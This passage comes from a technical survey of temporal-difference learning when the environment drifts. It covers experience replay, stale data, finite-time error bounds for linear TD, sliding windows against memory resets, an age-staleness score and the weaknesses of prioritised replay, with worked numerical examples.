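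Cheikhi and Russo point out that this shortcut causes bias if the chance of a sale at the checkout depends on which page the visitor saw, because the current state then leaves out information that matters for the future. Drift has the same effect on stored data, since an episode's regime affects what happens at B but the state does not record the regime.

Averaging complete returns avoids false combinations as long as no episode spans the change, but it still uses stale data. In the example, it values B at 0.5, although B is now worth 1. Its bias is exactly βM from the simple formula, where M is the change in the state's value, so the threshold applies if σ² is the variance of the returns. Complete returns are usually noisier than TD's targets.

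Mixing old and new data can also produce a smaller error than averaging the old and new values. The state from earlier pays 1 per step with γ = 0.99, and its value drops from 100 to 50.25 when a 1% risk of falling appears. If half of its stored transitions are stale, the estimated risk is 0.5% and least-squares TD gives a value of about 66.9. The average of the old and new values is 75.1, which is further from the current value.

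With linear features, each regime's A also depends on how often the agent visited each state. The combined matrix still gives stable updates if each regime's data follow that regime's long-run visit frequencies, but linear TD can diverge if they don't.

A learner can use data from other environments without biasing its final answer if it keeps separate estimates. In *Best of Both Worlds in Federated LSA* (Labbi, Mangold and Moulines, 2026), each agent has its own weights and combines its own update with the average update of all agents. If the weights converge, averaging all the agents' changes shows that the average update is zero. Each agent's own update must then also be zero, so each agent has reached its own fixed point. This holds for any nonzero extra weight on an agent's own update, however small. When the environments are similar enough, each agent also learns faster in proportion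 to the number of agents.

In that method, the environment each update comes from is known. A single agent in a drifting environment would need to label its stored transitions by regime and keep a separate set of weights for each, which is most plausible when a few known conditions recur.

### Replay in a fixed environment

Lim and Lee (2023), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning with Experience Replay*, proved how replay contributes to learning in an unchanging environment. They study a table of values learned from a single stream of experience, generated by the policy under evaluation. The learner first fills a memory of N transitions, then makes one update per step from a minibatch of L transitions, with a constant step size below 1.

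Their proof splits the noise in each update into the difference between the minibatch and the memory it is drawn from, and the difference between the memory and the long-run behaviour of the environment. A larger minibatch reduces the first difference, because the draws from the memory are independent. A larger memory reduces the second, because it contains more stretches of experience that are nearly independent. The number of these stretches depends on the mixing time τ, which Lim and Lee define as the number of steps until, from every starting state, the probability of being in any set of states is within 0.25 of its long-run value.

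Once the influence of the initial estimate has faded, the bound on the expected squared error has the form

C₁/√L + C₂√(τ/N) + η(C₃/L + C₄τ/N),

where the constants depend on the number of states, the rewards and the discount factor. Without replay, the usual bounds shrink only if the step size does, which slows learning. With replay, a learner can keep a large step size and reduce the bound by enlarging both the minibatch and the memory. The improvement is slow, since halving the first two terms takes a minibatch and a memory four times as large.

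The constants are also very large. With two equally common states, one action, rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the second term alone exceeds the largest possible squared error unless the memory holds more than 3 million mixing times of experience. The theorem is therefore much more useful for predicting how the error changes with L and N than for estimating its size.

When rewards and transition probabilities are fixed, a larger memory matches the long-run visit frequencies more closely, which is why the second term shrinks. Drift removes that assumption. A larger memory then contains transitions from more regimes, and its contents can differ more from those the current regime would produce. A larger minibatch still represents the memory more accurately, but that does not help if the memory is out of date.

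In the one-state example, where the value moves by 0.01 per step, plain TD with η = 0.1 had a squared lag of 1.00 and a noise error of 0.50. Adding a memory of 100 transitions, with minibatches large enough to match its average, reduces the noise error to about 0.37 but raises the squared lag to about 2.24. With η = 1, the same memory gives a total error of about 1.26, close to the 1.20 of plain TD at its best step size. Replay doesn't help here because the rewards are independent and there is only one state.

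Replay can help more when experience is correlated. Nakul, Li and Pananjady (2026) report in *Multiscale replay* that, in a fixed environment, the squared error due to noise after T updates on consecutive samples is of order τσ²/T. Updating on samples spaced about a mixing time apart reduces this to order σ²/T, but the learner must know the mixing time to choose the spacing. Their method avoids this requirement by starting with widely separated samples from the memory and shrinking the gap in stages. Under drift, which their analysis does not have to consider, wide spacing has the disadvantage that samples far apart in time are more likely to come from different regimes.

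### Why error bars mislead

Ordinary error bars do not show whether data are stale, because they measure only how much the estimate would vary with another random sample of the same kind.

If the mean has changed by 0.2 in the earlier example, where 900 of the 1,000 observations are stale, the average of all 1,000 is off by 0.18. Its standard error is only 0.032, however, so a 95% interval extends 0.062 on either side. The spread of the data hardly shows the problem, because mixing the two regimes raises the variance only from 1 to 1.0036.

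More data from the same mixture narrows the interval but leaves the bias at 0.18. If all later observations are fresh, the bias shrinks, but it takes about 7,500 of them to bring it below the half-width of the interval. With steady drift, the average of the full history becomes less accurate as the interval narrows. If the mean moves by 0.001 per step, the average after 1,000 steps is off by 0.5, although its standard error is only 0.032.

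Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, analyse the same problem for agents that learn to predict the next state from the current state and action. They use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction a mean and a standard deviation. For a given model, the standard deviation depends only on where the agent has collected data, not on what it observed there or when. It therefore stays small wherever there are many observations, even if the predictions there have become wrong.

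In a fixed environment, the prediction error is at most a multiple c of the standard deviation s, with high probability. When the environment changes between episodes, Iten and colleagues need another term:

error ≤ c·s + ξ × (total change in the dynamics since the oldest retained episode).

The factor ξ grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of retained episodes. Keeping more data reduces s but increases the second term, both because ξ grows and because the data span more change. An agent could in principle widen its error bars by the size of that term, but it would have to know how much the dynamics had changed.

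### Resets against sliding windows

To limit the extra term, Iten and colleagues consider two rules. One deletes all data every H episodes, and the other keeps a sliding window of the latest w. Their theorem bounds the regret, the total return lost over N episodes compared with the best policy for each episode. With p standing for H or w, and P for the total change in the dynamics, the bound for both rules is of order

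N/√p + p^(3/2) P,

apart from logarithmic factors and a measure of how complex the dynamics are. The first term is the cost of learning from little data, and the second is the cost of stale data. They balance when p is proportional to √(N/P), which makes the regret grow as N^(3/4)P^(1/4). The bound in *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes*, which uses exponential weights, has the same powers of the number of episodes and the amount of change.

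For a simple average, a sliding window is more accurate than periodic resets, even though the window's bound contains an extra logarithmic factor. Suppose the mean moves by 0.001 per step and the noise variance is 1. The best window holds about 126 observations and has an expected squared error of 0.012. The best reset period is about 320 steps, and its expected squared error averages 0.028 because the learner has very few observations just after each reset. A reset does better if it comes just after a sudden change, since it then removes every stale observation at once.

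If the agent keeps all its data, the bound grows faster than N unless the dynamics are constant. An upper bound alone doesn't prove that such an agent fails, but the steadily moving mean shows that keeping all the data can fail.

Experiments by Iten and colleagues support the same conclusion. In one, a simulated pendulum's maximum torque fell by half after ten episodes. Agents that used resets or windows recovered, but one that kept all its data did not. In another, a remote-controlled car had to park while its maximum throttle declined. After 30 episodes, the agent with resets could park, but the one that kept all its data could not.

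These results concern control, so they provide little evidence about the size of value errors. In the neural-network experiments, the forgetting agents also periodically moved their network weights partway back to random values, so deleting data may not explain the whole improvement. Actuator strength only declined, so the old data never became accurate again, which favours forgetting.

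## Linear TD on a single stream of experience

Most of the formulas so far apply to a single state, or to a table in which the learner updates every entry at once. In a single stream of experience, successive states resemble each other, some states rarely come up, and the features can usually only approximate the values. These complications slow learning even in a fixed environment, so this section starts with the bounds for that case.

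### What decays and what remains in a fixed environment

The averaged update of linear TD, b − Aθ, equals A(θ* − θ). The speed of learning therefore depends on how strongly A pulls the weights back towards θ*. Let ω be the largest number for which

xᵀAx ≥ ω‖x‖²

holds for every list of weights x, where ‖x‖ is the ordinary length of the list. With a small step size, each averaged update removes a fraction of at least about ηω of the remaining distance. In the one-state example, ω is κ.

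Bhandari and colleagues derive a lower bound on ω. Let m be the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix E[φφᵀ], which is the smallest mean square of any combination of features whose weight vector has length 1. Then ω is at least κm. To see why, suppose that an error x in the weights makes the current state's estimate wrong by ξ and the next state's by ξ′. Then xᵀAx is the average of ξ² − γξξ′. In the long run, current and next states have the same distribution, so the average of ξξ′ cannot exceed that of ξ². Therefore xᵀAx is at least κ times the average of ξ², and the average of ξ² is at least m‖x‖². This argument fails if current and next states have different distributions.

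For a table, m is the visit probability of the rarest state. With γ = 0.9 and 100 equally common states, ω is 0.001, so a step size of 0.1 gives an effective memory of 10,000 steps instead of 100. Nearly redundant features also weaken the pull. Suppose two states have features (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and each is always equally likely to come next. Only the small second feature distinguishes them, so ω is only 0.01. The guaranteed value κm is a tenth of that, because it allows for the worst possible transitions.

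For independent samples from the long-run distribution, features of length at most 1 and a constant step size of at most κm/8, Bhandari and colleagues prove

E‖θ_T − θ*‖² ≤ e^(−ηκmT) ‖θ₀ − θ*‖² + 2ησ²/(κm).

Here σ² is the mean squared size of the update at θ*, before multiplication by η. The first term is the influence of the initial weights, which decays exponentially. The second is a noise floor that can be lowered by reducing the step size, but not by adding more data.

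Their proof for a single trajectory needs a modified algorithm. Whenever the weights grow longer than a limit R, the learner scales them back to length R, which must be at least the length of θ*. The floor becomes

ηG²(9 + 12τ)/(2κm),

where G is the largest absolute reward plus 2R. The mixing time τ here counts the steps until the distribution of states is within η, rather than 0.25, of its long-run form. Roughly speaking, τ correlated observations are worth one independent one.

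The constants in these bounds are very loose. In the earlier example with γ = 0.9, a fair coin picks between states with rewards 2 and 0, and both states share one constant feature. The fixed point is 10, σ² is 1 and τ is 1. With η = 0.0125, the actual noise error is about 0.06. The bound for independent samples is 0.25, and the bound for a trajectory is about 635, although an estimate that starts between 0 and 20 can never have a squared error above 100. The trajectory bound guarantees a squared error below 1 only with a step size of about 0.00002, which means a memory of half a million steps.

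Srikant and Ying prove an error bound without assuming independent samples or limiting the weights. Their proof compares each update with the situation τ steps earlier. Over τ steps, the weights move only by an amount of order ητ, while the state of the process becomes nearly independent of where it was. Given the situation τ steps earlier, an update is therefore almost an unbiased sample of the averaged update. They measure the error with a weighted distance that the averaged update always shrinks. The influence of the initial weights again fades exponentially, and the squared error reaches a floor of order ητ after about τ + (1/η)log(1/η) steps, up to a constant. In the coin example, the theorem covers step sizes up to about 0.00004. At that limit, its floor is 0.39, while the actual noise error is 0.0002.

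They also bound higher moments of the error, which describe how often large errors occur. The lower of these moments are no larger than those of a Gaussian variable. But for linear updates in general, sufficiently high moments can be infinite at a constant step size, so very large errors can be more common than under a Gaussian approximation.

Typical errors are easier to predict under stronger assumptions. Bordelon, Masset and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning*, treat the features as Gaussian and calculate the whole learning curve for independent episodes. The error falls, then levels off at a plateau caused by sampling noise. The plateau's height depends on the step size, the discount factor and the number of episodes per update. The predictions agreed with small simulations, even with one episode per update.

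### What newer analyses add

Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2025), in *Finite Sample Analysis of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features*, drop the condition that no feature be redundant. Many weight vectors then solve Aθ = b, but all of them give the same values. For TD(λ) on a single trajectory, they bound the distance to the nearest solution. With suitable step sizes proportional to 1/(t+t₀), the squared distance falls roughly as (log t)/t. They point out that in continual learning nobody can rule out redundant features in advance. But their step sizes shrink over time, which is a poor choice if the environment keeps changing.

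Kobeissi and Berthier (2026), in *Fast and Robust Convergence Rate for TD(0) with Linear Function Approximation*, prove an error bound for independent samples that does not depend on m. They average the weights from all past updates and measure the error in the values, weighting each state by how often it occurs. A combination of features that hardly affects the values then hardly affects the error. After k updates, their bound on the squared error is of order 1/k and within a factor of 11 of the best possible. Earlier bounds either depended on m or fell only as 1/√k. The allowed step size does not depend on m either. For γ = 0.9 it can be almost 0.055, whereas the theorem of Bhandari and colleagues for independent samples allows only 0.000125 in the table with 100 states.

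However, averaging all past weights makes the estimate depend on the full history again. If the environment changes after n updates, the average is still wrong by half the change after n more updates, even if the current weights adapt immediately. Averaging only recent weights would limit this delay, but the theorem does not cover that kind of average.

### Adding drift to the weights

Now let the environment change, so that A, b and the fixed point depend on the time t. Let eₜ = θₜ − θₜ* be the tracking error and ζₜ the random part of the update. Then

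eₜ₊₁ = (I − ηAₜ)eₜ + ηζₜ − (θₜ₊₁* − θₜ*),

where I is the identity matrix. The update first shrinks the old error and adds noise, and then the fixed point moves.

The movement follows from the two equations Aₜθₜ* = bₜ and Aₜ₊₁θₜ₊₁* = bₜ₊₁. Write ΔA and Δb for the changes in A and b. Subtracting and rearranging gives

θₜ₊₁* − θₜ* = Aₜ₊₁⁻¹(Δb − ΔA θₜ*).

The inverse of A can lengthen a list of numbers by at most 1/ω, so the fixed point moves by at most

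v = (‖Δb‖ + ‖ΔA‖ ‖θₜ*‖)/ω.

The term with ΔA, which is zero when only the rewards change, grows with the size of the weights.

With small steps and steady movement v, the lag is at most about v/(ηω), or

(‖Δb‖ + ‖ΔA‖ ‖θ*‖)/(ηω²).

A weak pull therefore makes the fixed point more sensitive to changes and slows the correction of the resulting error. In the table with 100 equally common states, suppose every reward falls by 0.00001 per step, so that every value falls by 0.0001. With η = 0.1, a learner that updates all states at every step lags by 0.01, while one that follows a single trajectory lags by 1.

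The noise error is of order ητσ²/ω. It is already a squared distance, so the lag must be squared before the two are added:

squared tracking error ≈ v²/(ηω)² + Cητσ²/ω,

where C is a constant. This has the same form as Khodadadian's bound, with ω in place of κ, so the best step size again follows a cube-root rule. At the best step size, halving ω while v and the noise stay the same makes the squared error about 2.5 times as large.

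Parts of this argument rest on firmer ground than others. The formula for the movement is exact, and Bhandari and colleagues prove the lower limit on the pull. For independent samples from the current long-run distribution, the rest follows quickly from their proof. They show that one update reduces the expected squared distance to the fixed point by a factor of 1−ηω and then adds at most 2η²σ², with ω set to κm. The fixed point's next move adds at most v to the root-mean-square distance. When η is at most κm/8, the expected squared error therefore eventually stays below

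4.25 [v²/(ηω)² + ησ²/ω],

provided that v, σ² and ω are limits that hold throughout the run and the changes do not depend on the samples.

For a single trajectory, the factor τ is a heuristic extension. Srikant and Ying prove an error floor of order ητ when the long-run averages stay constant. Under drift, those averages change during the preceding τ steps used in their proof. The formula is plausible if little changes within one mixing time and ητ is small, but it does not follow from their theorem. It also omits an error that drift adds.

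### The visited states lag too

When transition probabilities change, so do the long-run visit frequencies, but the agent takes time to reach the states it will now visit more often. In the earlier example with γ = 0 and rewards 0 and 1, the fixed point is the long-run share of visits to the second state. Now suppose that at each step the process stays in its current state with probability 99%, and the coin flip determines the next state the other 1% of the time.

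When the coin becomes biased, the fixed point still drops at once from 0.5 to 0.1. But the probability of being in the second state falls gradually. After t steps it is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.99ᵗ, so half of the gap remains after 69 steps. With η = 0.1, the weights have a memory of only 10 steps and most of the lag comes from this gradual change in visits, but with η = 0.001, the weights have a memory of 1,000 steps and cause most of the lag.

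Walton (2020), in *An Adiabatic Theorem for Policy Tracking with TD-learning*, bounds this second lag. In physics, an adiabatic change is one slow enough for a system to stay near equilibrium throughout. Walton measures differences between distributions by total variation, which is half the summed absolute difference in probabilities. Let ρ be the largest total variation between the next-state distributions of any two states under the current transition matrix P. In the example, ρ is 0.99. After T steps, the distance between the actual distribution of states and the long-run distribution under P is at most

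ρᵀ × (initial distance) + Σₜ ρ^(T−t) ‖Pₜ − P‖,

where ‖Pₜ − P‖ is the largest total variation between the old and current next-state distributions from any state. Old transition matrices thus lose influence exponentially, and the visits have an effective memory of about 1/(1−ρ) steps. If the matrix changes by at most d per step and ρ stays the same, the visits eventually lag by at most ρd/(1−ρ)².

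The bound does not contain the step size η. Trailing visits shift the averaged update, and hence the weights. This shift grows with 1/ω and with the distance between the trailing visit frequencies and the long-run frequencies. Reducing η makes the weights respond more slowly but leaves the shift roughly the same. When each state has its own table entry, trailing visits affect only how often each entry gets an update.

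Walton also proves that if the changes in the transition matrix shrink to zero and ρ stays below some limit under 1, the distribution of states approaches the current long-run distribution, even if the matrix never converges.

The condition on ρ excludes many ordinary environments. ρ is 1 if two states have no possible next state in common, as in any long row of states where the agent moves one place at a time, including Hutter and Legg's chain. Walton shows that a process with random restarts can replace the original in a discounted problem, but an agent in the world usually can't restart at will.

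### Walton's rate for tables of values

Walton applies the theorem to TD(0) with a table of values and a single trajectory. Rewards stay fixed. At time t, the step size is proportional to t^(−a), with a between 0 and 1, and the transition matrix changes by at most a constant times t^(−p). In the simplest case, every state's long-run visit probability stays above a fixed positive number. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the largest error in any state after T steps is then, with high probability, at most

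T^(−(p−a)) + T^(−a/2).

The first term comes from the movement of the correct values and the second from noise. The error goes to zero if p is greater than a, so the environment must slow down faster than the step size shrinks. For p = 0.9, three choices of step size give:

| Step size | Movement term | Noise term | Fall in the slower term when T grows 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| t^(−0.3) | T^(−0.6) | T^(−0.15) | 2.8 times |
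| t^(−0.6) | T^(−0.3) | T^(−0.3) | 7.9 times |
| t^(−0.8) | T^(−0.1) | T^(−0.4) | 2.0 times |

The best choice is a = 2p/3, as long as this is below 1, and the error then falls as T^(−p/3). This rate agrees with the cube-root rule, in which the error is proportional to the cube root of the movement per step. The movement term also contains the factor γRmax/κ³ from the earlier worst-case lag.

With p = 0.9, the changes can add up to any amount given enough time. But drift at a constant rate corresponds to p = 0, for which the theorem does not guarantee convergence. If some states become ever rarer, so that the smallest visit probability falls as t^(−q), Walton's proof requires p > a + q and a > 3q, though Walton conjectures that a > q could replace a > 3q.

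Walton studies a changing policy rather than a changing environment. But the proof works from a sequence of transition matrices that does not depend on the learner's experience, so it also covers environment drift that follows the same pattern. Walton leaves linear TD to later work.

### Konda and Tsitsiklis on slowly varying chains

Konda and Tsitsiklis (2003), in *Linear stochastic approximation driven by slowly varying Markov chains*, had already proved a result that covers linear TD. Their learner follows a single trajectory and uses shrinking step sizes. A slowly changing parameter controls the transition probabilities and may also control the rewards and features. They prove that the distance between the weights and the current fixed point goes to zero with probability 1.

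The main conditions are:

- **Slower changes than steps.** If the step size shrinks as t^(−a) and the parameter's movement as t^(−p), p must be greater than a, as in Walton's simplest case. The classic conditions on step sizes also require a to be above ½ and at most 1.
- **A lasting pull.** The same positive lower limit on ω must hold for every value of the parameter.
- **Smooth dependence.** Small changes in the parameter must cause only small changes in A and b.

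The proof tracks the remaining averaged update, Aₜθₜ − bₜ, instead of the distance to the fixed point. Sampling noise disturbs this update but averages out. The change in A and b, divided by the step size, also disturbs it and causes the lag v/(ηω). This second disturbance vanishes because the changes shrink faster than the step size.

The parameter may depend on the learner's own estimates, which neither Walton nor Khodadadian allows. Konda and Tsitsiklis wanted to analyse actor-critic methods, in which one part of the agent estimates values and another slowly improves the policy using those estimates. A designer can make the policy change ever more slowly, but Konda and Tsitsiklis call the assumption of ever-slower change too restrictive and unnatural when the changes come from outside, as in environment drift. The theorem also gives no rate, so it cannot be used to work out how large the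 error is after any finite number of steps.

### When stale data make the weights diverge

Stale data usually make an estimate inaccurate, but in linear TD they can also make the weights grow without limit. The pull towards the fixed point depends on current and next states having the same distribution. A long run of consecutive transitions nearly guarantees this, even if the rules changed partway through, because each next state is also the current state of the following transition. For any sequence of n transitions,

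Σ ξᵢ(ξᵢ − γξᵢ₊₁) ≥ κ Σ ξᵢ² − (γ/2)(ξₙ₊₁² − ξ₁²).

Only the two ends of the sequence can weaken the pull, and their relative effect shrinks as n grows. So a large memory of complete, consecutive transitions is usually safe, however many regimes it contains.

The danger arises when a learner combines old state frequencies with new next states. For example, it might draw states from an old memory and generate their next states with an up-to-date model of the environment. Suppose state A has the single feature 1, state B has the single feature 2, every reward is 0, and γ is 0.9. The correct weight is 0. Both states used to lead to A or B with equal probability, but now both always lead to B. For a positive weight θ and step size η, an update from A has a target of 1.8θ and raises the weight by 0.8ηθ, while an update from B lowers it by only 0.4ηθ.

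If half of the remembered states are A, the average update raises the weight by 0.2ηθ. With η = 0.1, the weight grows by 2% per update and doubles every 35 updates. It diverges whenever more than a third of the updates start from A. This divergence doesn't occur in the real environment, because the agent leaves A and never returns. It also doesn't occur if the learner replays the old transitions with their original next states. Approximation error doesn't cause it, since the features can express the correct values exactly.

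*Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* (Overmars, Goseling and Boucherie, 2025) gives conditions under which such a combination is safe. In its setting, one process supplies the states and another, whose values the learner wants, supplies the next states. The first must be reversible, meaning that in the long run it moves from i to j as often as from j to i. Both processes must allow the same transitions, and every possible transition must also be possible in reverse. The two-state example violates the last condition.

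For each possible transition, take the probability of moving from i to j divided by the probability of moving from j to i. The mismatch c is the largest factor by which this ratio differs between the two processes. With shrinking steps that meet the classic conditions, linear TD converges with probability 1 if

γ < 2/(c+1).

With no mismatch, c is 1 and any discount factor below 1 works. c must be below about 1.22 when γ = 0.9, and below about 1.02 when γ = 0.99. In Hallak and Mannor's chain of 100 states, lowering the chance of stepping right from 0.51 to 0.49 gives c = (0.51/0.49)², or about 1.083. If the states come from one version and the next states from the other, the theorem guarantees convergence only for γ below 0.96.

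A more detailed condition in the same paper compares how often each state occurs as a next state and as a current state. With states from the 0.49 version, this condition raises the limit to 0.98 if the agent stays put when it tries to step off either end of the chain. Meeting either condition guarantees convergence, but a learner that violates both may still converge. A tabular learner needs neither condition, because with step sizes of at most 1, its updates can increase the largest error only through noise or changes in the correct values, regardless of how often each state occurs.

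### Which combinations have finite-time bounds

The results differ in the kind of estimate, the source of the data and the kind of change they allow. The linear results also apply to value tables that meet their conditions.

| Estimate | Data | Environment | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Independent samples | Fixed | Finite-time bound: Bhandari and colleagues; Kobeissi and Berthier |
| Linear | One trajectory | Fixed | Finite-time bound: Bhandari and colleagues, with a limit on the weights; Srikant and Ying; Xie and colleagues, with shrinking steps |
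| Table | Simulator, all states at once | Changing, with constant long-run visit frequencies | Finite-time bound: Khodadadian |
| Table | One trajectory | Changing transitions and visit frequencies, ever more slowly | Finite-time bound: Walton |
| Linear | One trajectory | Changing rewards, transitions and visit frequencies, ever more slowly | Convergence without a rate: Konda and Tsitsiklis |
| Linear | Independent samples from the current long-run distribution | Continuing drift | Bound by the short derivation above |
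| Linear | One trajectory | Continuing drift at a constant rate | Heuristic formula; not covered by the theorems in this table |

For a table with a simulator, continuing drift is manageable even if the visit frequencies change, provided that the bound applies to each state separately. With η at most 1, each update replaces the error in a state by a weighted sum of the old errors, plus noise and movement. The weights in this sum are never negative and add up to 1−ηκ. If no correct value moves by more than v per step and the noise in each state has variance at most σ², the expected squared error in every state therefore eventually stays below any level above

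v²/(ηκ)² + ησ²/(κ(2−ηκ)).

This argument fails for a single trajectory because the agent's next state depends on the same random transitions that cause the noise. With general linear features, the weights in the sum can also be negative.

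## When the age of a transition shows that it is stale

Forgetting by age assumes that older transitions fit the present environment less well. This is true after a single lasting change, because every stale transition is older than every fresh one. But when earlier conditions return, older transitions can fit better than newer ones.

### The age–staleness score

Yang and colleagues use an age–staleness score to measure how well age identifies stale data. The score is the probability that a stale transition picked at random from the memory is older than a randomly picked fresh one, with a tie counting as half. At a score of 1, every stale transition is older than every fresh one. At 0.5, age is no better than chance at telling them apart, and below 0.5 the stale transitions tend to be newer. The score is undefined if the memory contains only stale or only fresh transitions.

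Suppose a robot's motors run at full strength for 40,000 steps and then switch between half and full strength every 20,000 steps. The memory keeps every transition.

| Moment | Age–staleness score |
|---|---|
| First half-strength period | 1 |
| Full strength has just returned | 0 |
| 20,000 steps later, just before the next switch | 0.33 |
| Half strength has just returned | 0.67 |
| 20,000 steps later | 0.83 |

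With two regimes, every switch makes the stale transitions accurate and the accurate ones stale, so a score of 0.33 jumps to 0.67. The score can therefore swing widely even if its average is near 0.5. When full strength first returns, a window of the newest 20,000 transitions contains only stale data, and all the accurate transitions are older.

The score doesn't measure the size of the change or the amount of stale data in a given window. A thousand steps after a lasting change, the score is 1, yet 90% of the newest 10,000 transitions are stale. The score also suits gradual drift poorly, because every past transition is then slightly out of date.

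### Simulated robots with weakened motors

Yang and colleagues ran their main experiments on a simulated two-legged walker. The agent used DreamerV3, an algorithm that trains a neural-network model of the environment on stored transitions and improves its policy on sequences imagined with that model. One version of the agent drew on its full history, up to a million transitions, and the other on only the newest 10,000. They ran the comparison with five random seeds, and for each seed both versions started from the same partly trained agent. Each run lasted 130,000 frames, with the change after the first 40,000. The table gives the average return over the remaining 90,000, with standard errors for the differences.

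| Change | Average score | Full history | Newest 10,000 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motors permanently at half strength | 1.00 | 177 | 323 | +146 ± 38 |
| One motor permanently disabled | 1.00 | 232 | 404 | +172 ± 42 |
| Half and full strength alternate | 0.54 | 481 | 290 | −191 ± 17 |
| No change | – | 936 | 735 | −201 ± 25 |

The last row shows how much worse the agent does with a small memory when nothing is stale. After a lasting change, the benefit of the window outweighed this loss. The experimenters applied the window from the start of each run, so the agent using it had already fallen behind before the change. The table may therefore understate the benefit of deleting old data at the right moment.

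Two controls, run with a separate set of starting agents, support that reading. In the first, the memory held 10,000 transitions drawn evenly from the whole history. In the second, the agent kept every transition until the first change, cleared its memory once, and then kept every new transition.

| Change | Full history | Newest 10,000 | Even sample of 10,000 | Cleared once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
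| Permanent half strength | 220 | 288 | 128 | 425 |
| Alternating strength | 487 | 287 | 249 | 312 |

After the permanent change, the even sample did worse than the full history even though it was as small as the window, so the window's small size alone does not explain its success. Clearing the memory once worked best because it removed all the stale data immediately and kept all the fresh data afterwards. But when the loss of strength was temporary, clearing the memory once scored 175 points lower than keeping the full history.

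The size of the change mattered too. With motors permanently at 60% of full strength, the window lowered the return by 154 ± 36. At 50%, it raised the return by 68 ± 26. Forgetting therefore started to help when the loss of strength was between 40% and 50%. At 30% of full strength, every method did too badly for the comparison to be very informative. The earlier two-regime formula implies that such a threshold exists but doesn't give its value for a neural network. The threshold is probably high here because the network performs so much worse when it has little data.

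On a simulated cheetah, the window likewise raised the return by 184 points after permanent damage and lowered it by 126 under alternation. The results were less clear with a second learning algorithm, TD-MPC2. The window still lowered the return by 123 ± 13 points under alternation, but after permanent damage it raised the return by only 8 ± 15, and only three of five seeds improved. TD-MPC2 still had a return near 800 after the damage when it used its full history, so there was less room for improvement. In a test with steadily falling friction, the gain of 94 ± 58 was too uncertain to count as an improvement.

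Lee and Lee (2025) also found no consistent advantage for recent data in *GB-DQN*. They repeatedly changed gravity, mass or motor force in two small control tasks. A window of recent data did slightly better than a longer memory in one task (−149.6 against −154.8) and slightly worse in the other (−182.2 against −176.3). Both differences are smaller than the spread between results.

Yang and colleagues also tested a method that deliberately preserves a broad range of past experience, which avoided much of the dilemma. It had the highest average return in all three changing walker conditions (387, 418 and 484). When the environment did not change, it scored 816, which was between the scores for the window and the full history.

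### When the window is as long as the regime

The loss under alternation depends on the length of the window as well as on the return of old conditions. Each stored transition covered two frames, so the newest 10,000 transitions spanned 20,000 frames, exactly the length of each regime. Just after a switch, all the data in the window was stale, and the last of it was replaced just as the next switch arrived. On average, half the window was stale, the same share as in a long history that alternates evenly, so discarding older data brought little benefit.

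A shorter window can work well in the one-state example. Suppose the mean reward alternates between 1 and 0.8 every 10,000 steps, with γ = 0.9 and a reward variance of 1. After many switches, least-squares TD has the following average squared error.

| Data used | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Full history | 1.00 |
| Newest 10,000 | 1.34 |
| Newest 1,000 | 0.23 |

The short window is more than four times as accurate as the full history here, even though the full history's age–staleness score is close to 0.5. The score compares all pairs of transitions in the memory, but a window works if most of its own transitions are fresh. So when change recurs, forgetting by age is ruled out only if the learner needs more data than one regime supplies. The walker probably did need more, because 1,000 transitions cover just two of its episodes.

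Yang and colleagues also varied how often the old conditions returned. As the average score fell from 1.00 to 0.53, the effect of the window went from a gain of 146 to a loss of 287, and was close to zero at a score of 0.87. They point out that faster alternation also gives the agent less time in each regime, so the score may not explain the whole trend. Doubling the window to 20,000 transitions reduced the loss at every alternation rate they tried.

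### What a large TD error indicates

Another way to look for stale data is to check how badly each transition fits the current estimates. Many learners already compute this. Prioritised experience replay, which Tom Schaul and colleagues introduced, draws each transition with a probability proportional to

(|TD error| + ε)^α,

where ε is a small constant that gives every transition some chance. With α = 0 all transitions are equally likely, and a larger α favours those that the agent predicts badly. In a fixed environment, these are often the ones from which it has most to learn.

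A TD error measures how far a transition disagrees with the current estimate. Just after a change, a large error suggests that the transition is new, but once the estimate has adapted, it suggests that the transition is stale. The table shows this for the one-state example without noise, after the correct value has fallen from 10 to 8.

| Current estimate | TD error, stale transition | TD error, fresh transition |
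|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 9 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| 8 | +0.2 | 0 |

At first, fresh transitions get higher priority, which speeds up adaptation. Once the estimate is nearly right, stale transitions get higher priority, and each one replayed pushes the estimate back up. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* identifies this as a central weakness of TD-error priorities under drift.

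The effect on the final estimate depends on how much of the memory is stale. If 10% is stale, the estimate settles at 8.2 under uniform replay and at 8.5 with priorities proportional to the TD error (α = 1). If 90% is stale, it settles at 9.8 and 9.5 respectively. The priorities pull the estimate towards the midpoint between the old and new values, which helps only while most of the data are stale. Prioritised replay usually includes a correction that makes updates smaller for transitions it draws more often. A full correction restores the result of uniform replay, but the correction is often partial, at least early in training.

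Noise makes the size of the TD error a much weaker sign of staleness. If the rewards are normally distributed with variance 1 and the estimate has reached 8, a random stale transition has a larger absolute TD error than a random fresh one only 50.6% of the time. Age separates stale transitions from fresh ones perfectly in this case. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) describes the general problem: TD errors mix what an agent can still learn with randomness it can never predict. *Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise warns that prioritised replay keeps drawing transitions from which the agent can learn nothing.

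Bootstrapping can also produce a large TD error on an old transition that is still accurate. Suppose the reward at the exit of the earlier corridor has disappeared, and the last state's estimate has already fallen to 0, but the estimate for the state before it is still 0.9. An old record of the step between those two states is still accurate, and its TD error is −0.9. Replaying it would help correct the outdated estimate, so a rule that discarded old transitions as stale when their errors were large would remove some of the most useful data. Prioritised replay may also miss this transition, because its TD error was zero before the change and most implementations recompute a transition's priority only when they draw it again.

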